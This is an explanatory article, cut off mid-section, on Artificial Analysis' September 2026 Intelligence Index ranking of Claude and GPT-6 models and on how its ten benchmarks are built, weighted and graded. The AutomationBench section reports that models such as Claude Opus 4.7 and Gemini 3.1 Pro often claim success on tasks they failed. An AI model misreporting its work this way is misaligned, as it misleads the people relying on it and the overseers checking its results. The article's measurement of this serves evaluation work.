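# Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

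## The September 2026 ranking and the models in it

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranks language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs each model through several tests and publishes a weighted average of the results, on a scale up to 100. On 28 September 2026, the firm scored Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 56, the same day the AI company Anthropic released the model. This put Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, in second place, two points behind Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the X post in which Artificial Analysis announced the result.

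Both new models from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, scored lower. GPT-6 Astra, the more expensive one, scored 53, and GPT-6 Sol, which costs the same per token as Sonnet 5.5, scored 48. (Companies charge for models by the token, a small piece of text.) All four scores are from version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis tested each model at its highest effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it finishes.

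| Model | Maker | Score (version 4.3.2) | Effort level | Released | List price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | max, with fallback | 22 September 2026 | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 | max | 28 September 2026 | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | max | early September 2026 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 48 | max | 22 September 2026 | $2 / $10 |

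"Fallback" means that when a model's safeguards block a request, another and usually weaker model handles it.

The two OpenAI scores are calculated from that of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 47 on version 4.3.2 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 29 September, one day after the ranking, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the new model five points above GPT-5.6 Sol, four above GPT-6 Sol and one below Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore scores 52, GPT-6 Sol 48 and Astra 53. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a trade site's article on the launch, also gives 48 for GPT-6 Sol.

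Astra, OpenAI's best model, may have shared third place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 9 September, reported the two models tied for first at 53 on version 4.3 of the index. Astra still scored 53 after the small revision to version 4.3.2. Fable 5.1 probably did too, but a change of one point in either direction would have broken the tie.

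### Tokens, effort levels and benchmarks

A language model writes text one token at a time, working out each token from all the text before it. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. Customers pay one rate for input tokens, the text that goes into the model, and a higher rate for output tokens, the text that comes out. For all four models in the table, the output rate is five times the input rate. Customers also pay the output rate for the long stretches of reasoning that current models write before answering, even though much of it is hidden from them.

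The effort level, which usually runs from low to max, controls how long those stretches of reasoning get. *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, in the Claude Platform Docs, describes it as the control for thinking depth, delay and cost. The programmer Simon Willison tested the max setting on the day Opus 5.5 came out, using a task Willison gives every new model, which is to write code for an image of a pelican riding a bicycle. In both attempts, Opus 5.5 reasoned until it reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens and returned no picture. Each failure took nearly 20 minutes and cost $2.56, at $20 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*). Willison came to suspect that the max setting was useless, but two attempts at one drawing are weak evidence for that, and Opus 5.5 took first place on the index at the same setting.

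Few people use these models the way the firm tested them. Anthropic sets Opus 5.5 to medium effort by default and Sonnet 5.5 to high, so customers who keep the defaults are running different configurations from the ones that scored 58 and 56.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, tests models on multi-step programming jobs in a terminal, a text window for giving a computer commands. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on it and the previous Sonnet scored 10.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index combines ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0.

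### Who Artificial Analysis is

Companies publish their own benchmark results when they launch a model, but they choose the benchmarks and the rivals. Digital Matters pointed out that OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 at launch, although Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about ninety minutes earlier. OpenAI had almost no time to test Opus 5.5, so anyone who wanted to compare the two new models had to look elsewhere, for example to Artificial Analysis.

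Artificial Analysis (2026) says it independently analyzes AI models and hosting providers, the companies that run models for paying customers. It runs the index's tests itself instead of collecting the makers' figures. It also measures speed and price, and it ranks coding agents, image generators and speech models separately. Its charts for version 4.3.2 draw on 673 entries, many of them the same model at different effort levels. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives a median score of 25 for the models it compares with Opus 5.5, so even GPT-6 Sol, last in the table above, ranks high on the full list.

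Artificial Analysis works with the companies it ranks. In July 2026 it helped OpenAI by testing three GPT-5.6 models before their release, as it disclosed in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Early access lets a tester publish a score on launch day, but it also gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms with the makers. The September ranking shows no sign of favouring OpenAI, whose models trailed both of Anthropic's new ones.

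Scores are comparable only within one version of the index, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing old tests with harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July on an earlier form of version 4, but it scores 47 on version 4.3.2. Comparing its July score with the September table would wrongly place this older, weaker model above Opus 5.5.

### Where each model stands in its maker's range

At the end of September Anthropic had four models on its price list. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, Opus 5.5 $4 and $20, Sonnet 5.5 $2 and $10, and the small Haiku 4.5 $1 and $5. Opus 5.5 was the flagship, although Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) counts Fable 5.1, released only a few weeks earlier, among the company's prior flagships. *Introducing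 Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls Opus 5.5 the new leading model and puts it level with Fable 5.1 on most work. Opus 5.5's score on the index is also level with Fable 5.1's, if not higher.

Of its two newer models, Anthropic built Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgment. It recommends Sonnet 5.5, which is faster and cheaper, for everyday tasks with clear limits, fixing bugs, and making documents, slides and spreadsheets. The two models are only two points apart on the index, which a customer would not expect from these descriptions.

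OpenAI's GPT-6 range had three models, with much wider price gaps between them. Astra cost $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5.1. Sol cost a fifth of that, and Luna, the smallest model, cost a hundredth. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes Sol and Luna as workhorses for common business tasks that need less intelligence, and Astra as the model for the hardest jobs. OpenAI had just halved Sol's price from the $4 and $20 it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by a fifth on the same day. Willison called this a price war and noted that it had not reached the top tier, where both companies still charged $10 and $50.

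Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are direct competitors with identical token prices, and Sonnet 5.5 led by eight points. A day later, GPT-6.1 Sol cut that lead to four points at the same list prices. Sonnet 5.5 was three points ahead of Astra at a fifth of the token price. However, token price alone does not determine the cost of a task, because one model may use several times as many tokens on it as another.

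Anthropic raised the score of its mid-priced model by 18 points without changing the price, while OpenAI gained one point from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol and halved the price. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives Sonnet 5, the model that Sonnet 5.5 replaced, a score of 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index. Anthropic's flagship improved much less, from 51 for Opus 5 to 58 for Opus 5.5. The gap between Sonnet and Opus on this version therefore shrank from 13 points to two.

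### The precedent of February 2026

Sonnet and Opus had come this close once before, in February 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 on an early form of version 4. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), Anthropic then held the first two places for the first time, though OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also scored 51 and was practically level with Sonnet 4.6. In the previous generation, Sonnet and Opus were seven points apart.

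Sonnet 4.6 scored eight points higher than Sonnet 4.5 but used about three times as many output tokens over the whole index, 74 million against 25 million. Opus 4.6 used 58 million. Nearly two thirds of Sonnet 4.6's tokens went into a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. With Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also began letting developers choose an effort level instead of setting a token budget for the model's reasoning, and Artificial Analysis ran it at the max level.

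Sonnet 4.6 cost 40% less per token than Opus 4.6, but because it used more tokens, Artificial Analysis paid only 16% less to run the index on it ($2,088, compared with $2,486 for Opus). These figures exclude Anthropic's discounts for input that a model has already read. Artificial Analysis concluded that choosing Sonnet over Opus made sense in fewer cases than ever.

But the cheaper model, Sonnet 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on two of the ten benchmarks. It scored 53% to Opus 4.6's 46% on the version of Terminal-Bench current at the time, and it led narrowly on GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks from many occupations. Artificial Analysis called Sonnet 4.6 the strongest model it had tested for agentic use, meaning work that a model does over many steps with tools.

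The 13-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 suggests that the closeness did not last into the next generation. The comparison is imperfect because that gap comes from version 4.3.2, whose harder tests may spread models further apart than the February tests did. But a mid-priced model can evidently draw level with a flagship in one release and fall behind again in the next, which is a reason to ask what explains the two-point gap in September.

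The ranking can be read in three ways. The simplest is that Sonnet 5.5 is nearly as capable as Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship, at half the price per token. Another is that Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 because it used more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had measured before. The order may also depend on which tests the firm counts. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the selection for version 5 a month later, Astra scored one point below Opus 5.5.

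## The ten tests in the index

Artificial Analysis sorts the ten tests in version 4.3.2 of the index into four categories: agents, coding, general and scientific reasoning. The tests contain about 9,750 tasks and questions, but 6,000 are short factual questions from one test. The model works as an agent in four of the tests, using tools such as a terminal or business software, and answers written prompts in the other six.

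| Category | Test | Size | What the model produces | Grader | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | Language models | Yes |
| Agents | GDPval-AA v2.1 | 220 tasks | Documents and other work files | Language models | No |
| Agents | AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks | Changes in simulated business apps | Program | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks | A finished job in a terminal | Program | No |
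| Coding | SciCode | 288 subproblems | Python functions | Program | No |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions | A short fact, or an admission of not knowing | Language model | Yes, except 600 questions |
| General | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks | An answer based on a long PDF | Language model | No |
| General | AA-LCR v1.1 | 100 questions | An answer based on several long texts | Language model | No |
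| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 questions | An exact answer or a choice | Language model | No |
| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | 70 problems | Numbers, formulas or functions | Program | Solutions only |

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts, with instructions but no worked examples. Models that reason before answering may write as many output tokens as their makers allow. When the firm runs a task several times, it averages the scores, so a model that solves a task in two runs out of three gets two thirds of the credit.

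### Office work with tools

AA-Briefcase simulates projects that would take a consultant or an analyst weeks. Artificial Analysis created the test with experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. Its four projects cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry. The firm's *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The files are messy, and some contradict one another.

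For each of the 91 tasks, the model gets written instructions, the files for that week of the project and a Linux machine with no internet connection. It then has up to 500 turns to produce files such as a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up. A turn is one message from the model and any commands it runs. The scored tasks are secret, but the firm has published a fifth project as a sample, about due diligence, the checks an investor makes before a deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* shows an example of what models submit for it, a market overview in PDF.

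Models start each task without their own earlier work. For tasks in later weeks, the firm may give every model the same version of the earlier results. A mistake in the first week therefore cannot spoil the rest of the project. This makes the results easier to compare, but the test cannot measure whether a model would build on its own mistakes for several weeks.

The firm grades each task on a rubric, analytical quality and presentation. The rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. For analytical quality and for presentation, a language model compares two models' files for the same task and picks the better set. The firm converts the rubric pass rates into artificial matches between models, then combines all three grades into an Elo rating, a number computed from pairwise comparisons.

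When the firm launched the test in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty seems to come from finding and combining information. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files.

Claude, GPT and Gemini models do the grading, so Anthropic and OpenAI models help grade other models from their own companies. To limit favouritism, Artificial Analysis uses a panel with one judge from each of the three companies for the rubric, and a panel of newer models from the same companies for the comparisons. But only one judge decides each verdict, so a biased judge could still distort about a third of them. The rubric judges also never see the project's source files and are told to accept any citation that is specific and well formed, so a model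 could meet some criteria by citing a document that does not support its claim.

GDPval-AA v2.1 covers far more kinds of work, but through separate tasks rather than long projects. Its 220 tasks come from a public OpenAI dataset and span 44 occupations in nine major industries. The model again has a Linux machine, but it can also search the web. It has 250 turns to deliver documents, spreadsheets, diagrams or other files. The firm had to repair some of the dataset's Office files because they would not open properly.

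GDPval-AA compares submissions in pairs rather than scoring them against a rubric. A judge sees the task and two submissions, labelled A and B in random order, and picks the better one without knowing which models wrote them. The firm pairs each new model with a wide range of others, then concentrates on models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative. The resulting Elo ratings are purely relative, so they show which models' work the judges preferred but not whether a client would have accepted it. An earlier version gave the scale a human reference point by setting experts' work at 1,000. Version 2.1 instead anchors the scale to a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

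When GDPval-AA joined the index in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged every pair, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about that update. Any preference peculiar to Gemini could affect every rating. In June, Artificial Analysis switched to three judges from different companies, with one of them deciding each comparison, as in AA-Briefcase.

AutomationBench-AA tests models on office chores that involve several programs. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps, created the original test. Artificial Analysis runs 657 unpublished tasks from it in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other apps. The model gets one instruction and has up to 50 turns to find out which commands the apps accept, look up what it needs and make the changes.

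*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives a sample task in which a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event clash at two in the afternoon. The model must look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary in a specified Slack channel. The Zoom meeting is a product review with outside partners, but the calendar event has priority under the rules because it includes the chief technology officer. The task also contains several traps. One of the partners has emailed to ask for the opposite decision, and the rules require the model to ignore such requests from outsiders. Another Zoom meeting at the same hour already carries the "rescheduled" label, and a third event mentions two o'clock in a different time zone.

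A program then checks the final state of the apps. Shepard and Salimans specify eleven checks for this task: five things the model must do and six it must avoid, such as posting in the wrong channel. Checking the apps rather than the model's own report makes sense because models often declare success when they have failed. In Zapier's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

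Zapier gives no credit for a partly finished task, because businesses do not want half-finished workflows. Artificial Analysis instead gives a model credit for the share of the objectives it completed, but scores the task zero if the model violated a guardrail by doing something it had to avoid. In the calendar example, a model that left a meeting's ID number out of its summary would lose part of the credit. If the model also posted to the wrong channel, it would score zero. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Artificial Analysis publishes both figures and uses the partial-credit score in the index.

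The main weakness of AutomationBench is that AI models helped to write the tasks, and people checked only samples of them, so some may be unrealistic or impossible. To test whether the tasks were solvable, Zapier gave models hints about which commands to use. Even small models then scored between 80% and 100%, so most of the tasks must be solvable. The program's checks are also literal. In another sample task, the model has to announce a fire drill, and the program looks for the exact text "Due: 2026-02-18". A model that wrote the same date in another format would fail that check.

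### Code that has to run

Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model must do in a terminal, drawn from software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Researchers at Stanford University developed the test with the Laude Institute and volunteers from the open-source community. Until June 2026, the index used an older edition, whose tasks were easier and included installing Windows XP, recovering a password, modernizing a program in the old language COBOL and playing the text adventure Zork.

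Artificial Analysis runs each job three times, with a limit of 500 steps. It uses mini-swe-agent, one of several available harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and run it through a task. Each job has its own automatic tests, and a model must pass all of them to get any credit. The tests run in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment, so that the model cannot tamper with them.

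This method depends on the tests correctly detecting whether a task is finished. Artificial Analysis now also lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated tests. The September ranking used the original tests. The ranking may still be right, since any faulty tests may have hurt all the models about equally, but with only 66 tasks, a few faulty tests could affect it.

SciCode tests programming for scientific research. Its 288 subproblems come from laboratory problems in 16 disciplines. For each one, the model gets a description of the larger problem, the code for the earlier steps, background notes by a scientist, and the name and inputs of the next function. It must write that function in Python, and a program tests whether it works. Because the notes supply much of the science, the test mainly measures how well a model can turn science into code. Artificial Analysis scores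 each subproblem separately, so a model can earn credit for one step even if it gets the rest of the problem wrong.

Until September 2026, the firm stopped any SciCode program that ran for more than 60 seconds and counted it as a failure. Some of these programs were correct but slow. In version 4.2 of the index, the firm raised the limit to 300 seconds, ran each program in isolation so that others could not slow it down, and graded the models again.

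### Facts, documents and long texts

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without looking anything up. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science and mathematics. The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit that it does not know than to give a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample question about how much heat a short ton of coal coke releases, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

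The firm computes two results from these four grades. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 20, its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If it had guessed on those 20 questions and got four right, its accuracy would have risen to 54%, but its hallucination rate would have risen to 100%.

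The index counts accuracy and the absence of hallucination as two separate results, so a model that declined every question would score zero for accuracy and full marks for not hallucinating. This is unlikely in practice, because even the most cautious model that Jackson and colleagues tested attempted 42% of the questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 generated, filtered and revised the questions, which might favour OpenAI's models if the wording suits them. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. At first, the firm used a Google model to grade the answers, because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives did. In August 2026 the firm switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so for the September ranking OpenAI's models both wrote the questions and graded the answers. The firm has since corrected or removed faulty questions, but the September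 ranking used the original set.

In GDP.pdf, the model must answer a professional's question about a long document. The data company Surge AI created the test from 100 such documents, including insurance policies, leases, construction plans and medical guidelines, with 4,592 pages in all. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model has to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. The dates are in a table that runs over several pages, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the top five. Most of the models ignored the footnote. In another task, the model has to decide whether a car insurance policy pays out after a collision with a motorhome that someone lives in full-time. The policy's main clause suggests that it does, but later exclusions rule it out.

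Each of the 100 tasks has a rubric, with an average of about 13 criteria per task and 1,275 in total. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets all of that task's criteria. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass a 13-criterion task only about a quarter of the time. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times and uses GPT-5.6 Luna to judge each criterion separately. The judge receives the question and the answer but not the document, so its grading relies entirely on the criteria being right.

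Surge AI sends each model the original PDF, so its results also depend on the software each company uses to convert PDFs. Artificial Analysis tries to remove this difference by extracting the text itself and sending it to every model, along with page images if the model accepts them. The results of the two versions are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 30.7% of the tasks in Surge AI's version and 28.2% in Artificial Analysis's. Artificial Analysis cannot remove the bias in how the questions were chosen. Surge AI kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious error on it, so, as Garre and colleagues point out, the low pass rates do not measure how often models fail at ordinary document work.

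AA-LCR v1.1 (LCR stands for "long context reasoning") also tests the use of long texts, but here the model has to combine information from several documents. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens of text, roughly 75,000 words. The texts include company reports, legal documents, academic papers, government consultations and surveys. A language model compares each answer with the official one and marks it correct or incorrect.

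Artificial Analysis corrected 16 of the test's 100 official answers in version 1.1, which joined the index on 4 September 2026, and gave the grader clearer instructions. The errors could have changed a model's result on this test by as much as 16 percentage points. The firm had already used the test for a year, but it made the corrections in time for the September ranking.

### Science questions

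Humanity's Last Exam covers mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. The test comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 of its 2,500 questions that consist entirely of text, so that it can compare models that accept images with models that do not. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require an exact answer, such as a number or a name. The model must give an explanation and a confidence level with its answer, but only the answer counts towards the score. GPT-5.6 Luna checks whether the answer matches the official one.

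The exam's creators tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the results to select the hard ones. This may put those models at a disadvantage, and the firm advises against comparing them directly with others. It does not affect the September ranking, because all the models at the top are much newer. Errors in the questions matter more for that ranking. The exam's creators have since cleaned up the set and cut it to 1,000 questions, but the firm adopted the revised version only after September.

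CritPt tests whether models can solve the kind of physics problems that come up in research. Physicists wrote its 70 problems for the test, so the solutions are not in any textbook or paper. The answer may be a number, a formula or a Python function, which makes guessing much harder than on a multiple-choice test. The model first works through the problem, then puts its answer into a fixed format. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times and submits the answers to a server run by the test's creators, who keep the solutions private.

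Specialists wrote these problems. The creators later reviewed them with other physicists and corrected errors, typos and statements that left out necessary information. They also made the grading more robust in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis regraded all the models on the revised test. The September scores come from the original problems and grading. The test has only 70 problems, so each is worth 1.4 percentage points.

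### Public and private tests

Six of the ten tests are public. Anyone can download the tasks and usually the answers, so both may end up in the text that companies use to train new models. A model can then do well by remembering an answer instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination. This can happen by accident, but a company could also train its models on the tests deliberately. GDP.pdf is especially exposed because Surge AI has published the questions and grading criteria for all 100 tasks.

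In January 2026, the firm dropped three older public tests because models had near-perfect scores on them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 97% on one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems. Such a test is saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Contamination may have contributed to the high scores, but they don't prove it, since models had also become much better at mathematics.

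The firm has responded by giving more weight to private tests. Tests with private questions or answers account for 45% of the score in version 4.3.2, compared with 20% in version 4.1. But they are not all private to the same degree:

- For AA-Briefcase, the firm has kept the instructions, source files and grading criteria secret.
- For AutomationBench, Zapier has published 600 other tasks of a similar kind, which a company could use for practice. The private tasks include extra difficulties, so that practice on the public ones should help less.
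- For AA-Omniscience, the firm has published 600 of the 6,000 questions, or 10%, and they still counted towards the September scores.
- For CritPt, only the solutions are private.

Even private tests can't be kept secret from the AI companies. To test a model that runs only on its maker's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to that company. It also sends the grading criteria for AA-Briefcase to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models act as judges. The tests are safe only as long as these companies don't train on this material, and there is no sign that any of them has.

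### What the index leaves out

The index is almost entirely in English, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model works in other languages. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for those, based on multiple-choice questions in 16 languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba. The firm also tests speech and image understanding separately, although images play a small part in the main index. Models that accept images see the pages of the GDP.pdf documents and can look at pictures while working on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA.

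None of the ten tests involves a conversation. The model gets its instructions at the start and cannot ask the person who wrote them what they meant. Until early September 2026, the index included a test in which models handled customer support for a bank while another model played the customer. Artificial Analysis replaced it with AutomationBench-AA. It had already removed a test of how precisely models follow instructions about things like word counts and formatting. Both abilities matter a great deal to people who use these models as chatbots.

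The firm has separate tests for some specialist work, such as writing legal documents, answering medical questions and finding the cause of computer failures. In December 2026 it introduced a safety index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. None of these tests count towards the Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index also doesn't measure the finished products that many customers use, such as coding assistants, which come with their own harnesses and instructions. Artificial Analysis runs the models in harnesses it chooses, so a model may do better or worse in the product a customer buys.

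## How ten results become one score, and its margin of error

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the index as a weighted average. The firm expresses each test result as a number from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the test's weight and adds up the products:

index score = 100 × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*s*₁₁)

Here *s* is a result and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ten tests give eleven results because AA-Omniscience counts twice. These are the weights for version 4.3:

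| Test | Weight | Result that enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Elo rating, converted |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | Elo rating, converted |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Average share of objectives completed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of attempts passed |
| SciCode | 10% | Share of subproblems solved |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |
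| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 1 minus the hallucination rate |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | Share of attempts that met every criterion |
| AA-LCR | 5% | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |
| CritPt | 10% | Share of attempts that were correct |

The September ranking used version 4.3.2, which almost certainly kept the version 4.3 weights. The firm's version history lists no weight changes for 4.3.1 or 4.3.2. Version 5.0 later cut GDP.pdf from 10% to 5% and left CritPt at 10%, so both still had their version 4.3 weights until then.

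The two updates affected only AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. Version 4.3.1 introduced newer models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to judge the pairwise comparisons. Version 4.3.2 changed how the firm calculates Elo ratings from those comparisons.

The weights determine how much a model gains or loses by guessing on AA-Omniscience. In the earlier example, the cautious model's accuracy of 50% adds 5 points to its index score, and its non-hallucination rate of 40% adds another 2. If it guesses instead of declining, accuracy adds 5.4 points and non-hallucination adds nothing. Guessing therefore lowers its score by 1.6 points, almost as much as the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

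### Elo ratings on a percentage scale

Nine of the eleven results are percentages to begin with. The other two are Elo ratings, which have no natural maximum. The firm converts them with this formula:

*s* = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0%, and ratings above 2,500 count as 100%. The scale is linear in between, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Another 100 rating points add five percentage points, which are worth 0.75 index points on AA-Briefcase and 0.5 on GDPval-AA.

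The firm's choice of numbers in this formula affects how much the two tests matter. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, a given difference between two ratings would count twice as much, although the official weights would stay the same. The firm says it may adjust the parameters for AA-Briefcase as models improve.

The converted percentages depend on the rating the firm assigned to a reference model on each scale, so they don't measure how much of the work a model did correctly. On GDPval-AA, the firm set DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, which converts to 55%. On AA-Briefcase, it set GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000, which converts to 25%.

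Since version 4.3.2, the firm has calculated both ratings with a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges that sometimes prefer the worse of two submissions. If one model wins 70% of its comparisons with another, and the judges get one comparison in ten wrong, the first model's work was actually better in 75% of them, because 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. On the usual Elo scale, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 points and a 75% win rate to a gap of 191. Allowing for the judges' mistakes therefore widens the gap by 44 points, which on AA-Briefcase adds 0.33 index points. The firm says the change shifted the ratings but left the order of the models largely the same.

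A model's Elo rating can change even if the model does not, because every new model brings new comparisons. To keep index scores stable, the firm freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, but the rating it publishes for the individual test can still change. Raschka (2026), whose online gallery of language models lists their index scores, warns that a total calculated from the published results may therefore differ slightly from the official one. The drawback of freezing is that the index keeps a model's first rating even if later comparisons suggest it was too high or too low.

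### Scores with fallback

Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback", so its score of 58 includes some answers from another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5, explains that the model refuses to answer if Anthropic's safeguards flag a request sent through the company's developer interface. The tester can then send the request to the fallback model, as Artificial Analysis does, or count the task as a failure.

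Artificial Analysis (2026) tested another Claude model, Fable 5, in June and recorded fallback on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's own average was below 5% of sessions, but ordinary users ask fewer questions about advanced biology and chemistry. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, produced about 4% of the output tokens.

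Counting blocked tasks as failures could have changed the September ranking. Suppose the safeguards blocked 4% of Opus 5.5's tasks, spread evenly over the index, and the fallback model scored as well on them as Opus 5.5 did on the rest. If the firm had counted those tasks as failures, Opus 5.5 would have lost 4% of its 58 points, or 2.3 points, which would have erased its lead over Sonnet 5.5. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a weaker fallback model would have earned fewer points on those tasks.

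The firm's rule makes sense for customers, who can also turn on the fallback, but it is less suitable for measuring what Opus 5.5 can do by itself. Sonnet 5.5 and the two OpenAI models are ranked without a fallback, so a blocked question can lower their scores, although the firm considers the effect too small to matter.

### What a lead on one test is worth

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, according to Artificial Analysis. The benchmark has a weight of 10%, so Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points puts it 0.71 index points ahead. Since both models scored 53 overall on version 4.3 of the index, Fable 5.1 must have made up most of this difference on other benchmarks. It did better than Astra on AA-Briefcase and SciCode.

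Larger differences on a single test do noticeably affect the total. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 19.2 percentage points less than Astra. That gap accounts for 1.9 of the six index points between the two models. Astra's lead of 1.8 percentage points over SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 on AutomationBench-AA contributes only 0.09 index points.

To gain a two-point lead on the index from one test alone, a model would need to be ahead by:

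- 20 percentage points on a test with a weight of 10%, such as Terminal-Bench or SciCode
- 40 percentage points on a test with a weight of 5%, such as AA-LCR
- 267 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which on the usual scale means winning about 82% of direct comparisons

Opus 5.5 could also be two percentage points ahead of Sonnet 5.5 on every test. The index score would be the same either way, so a customer can't tell from it whether Opus 5.5 is slightly better at most things or much better at one or two.

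Rounding also adds uncertainty. The firm publishes index scores as whole numbers, so Opus 5.5's 58 could be anything from 57.5 to 58.5, and Sonnet 5.5's 56 anything from 55.5 to 56.5. Before rounding, the gap between them is therefore between one and three points.

### Two kinds of chance

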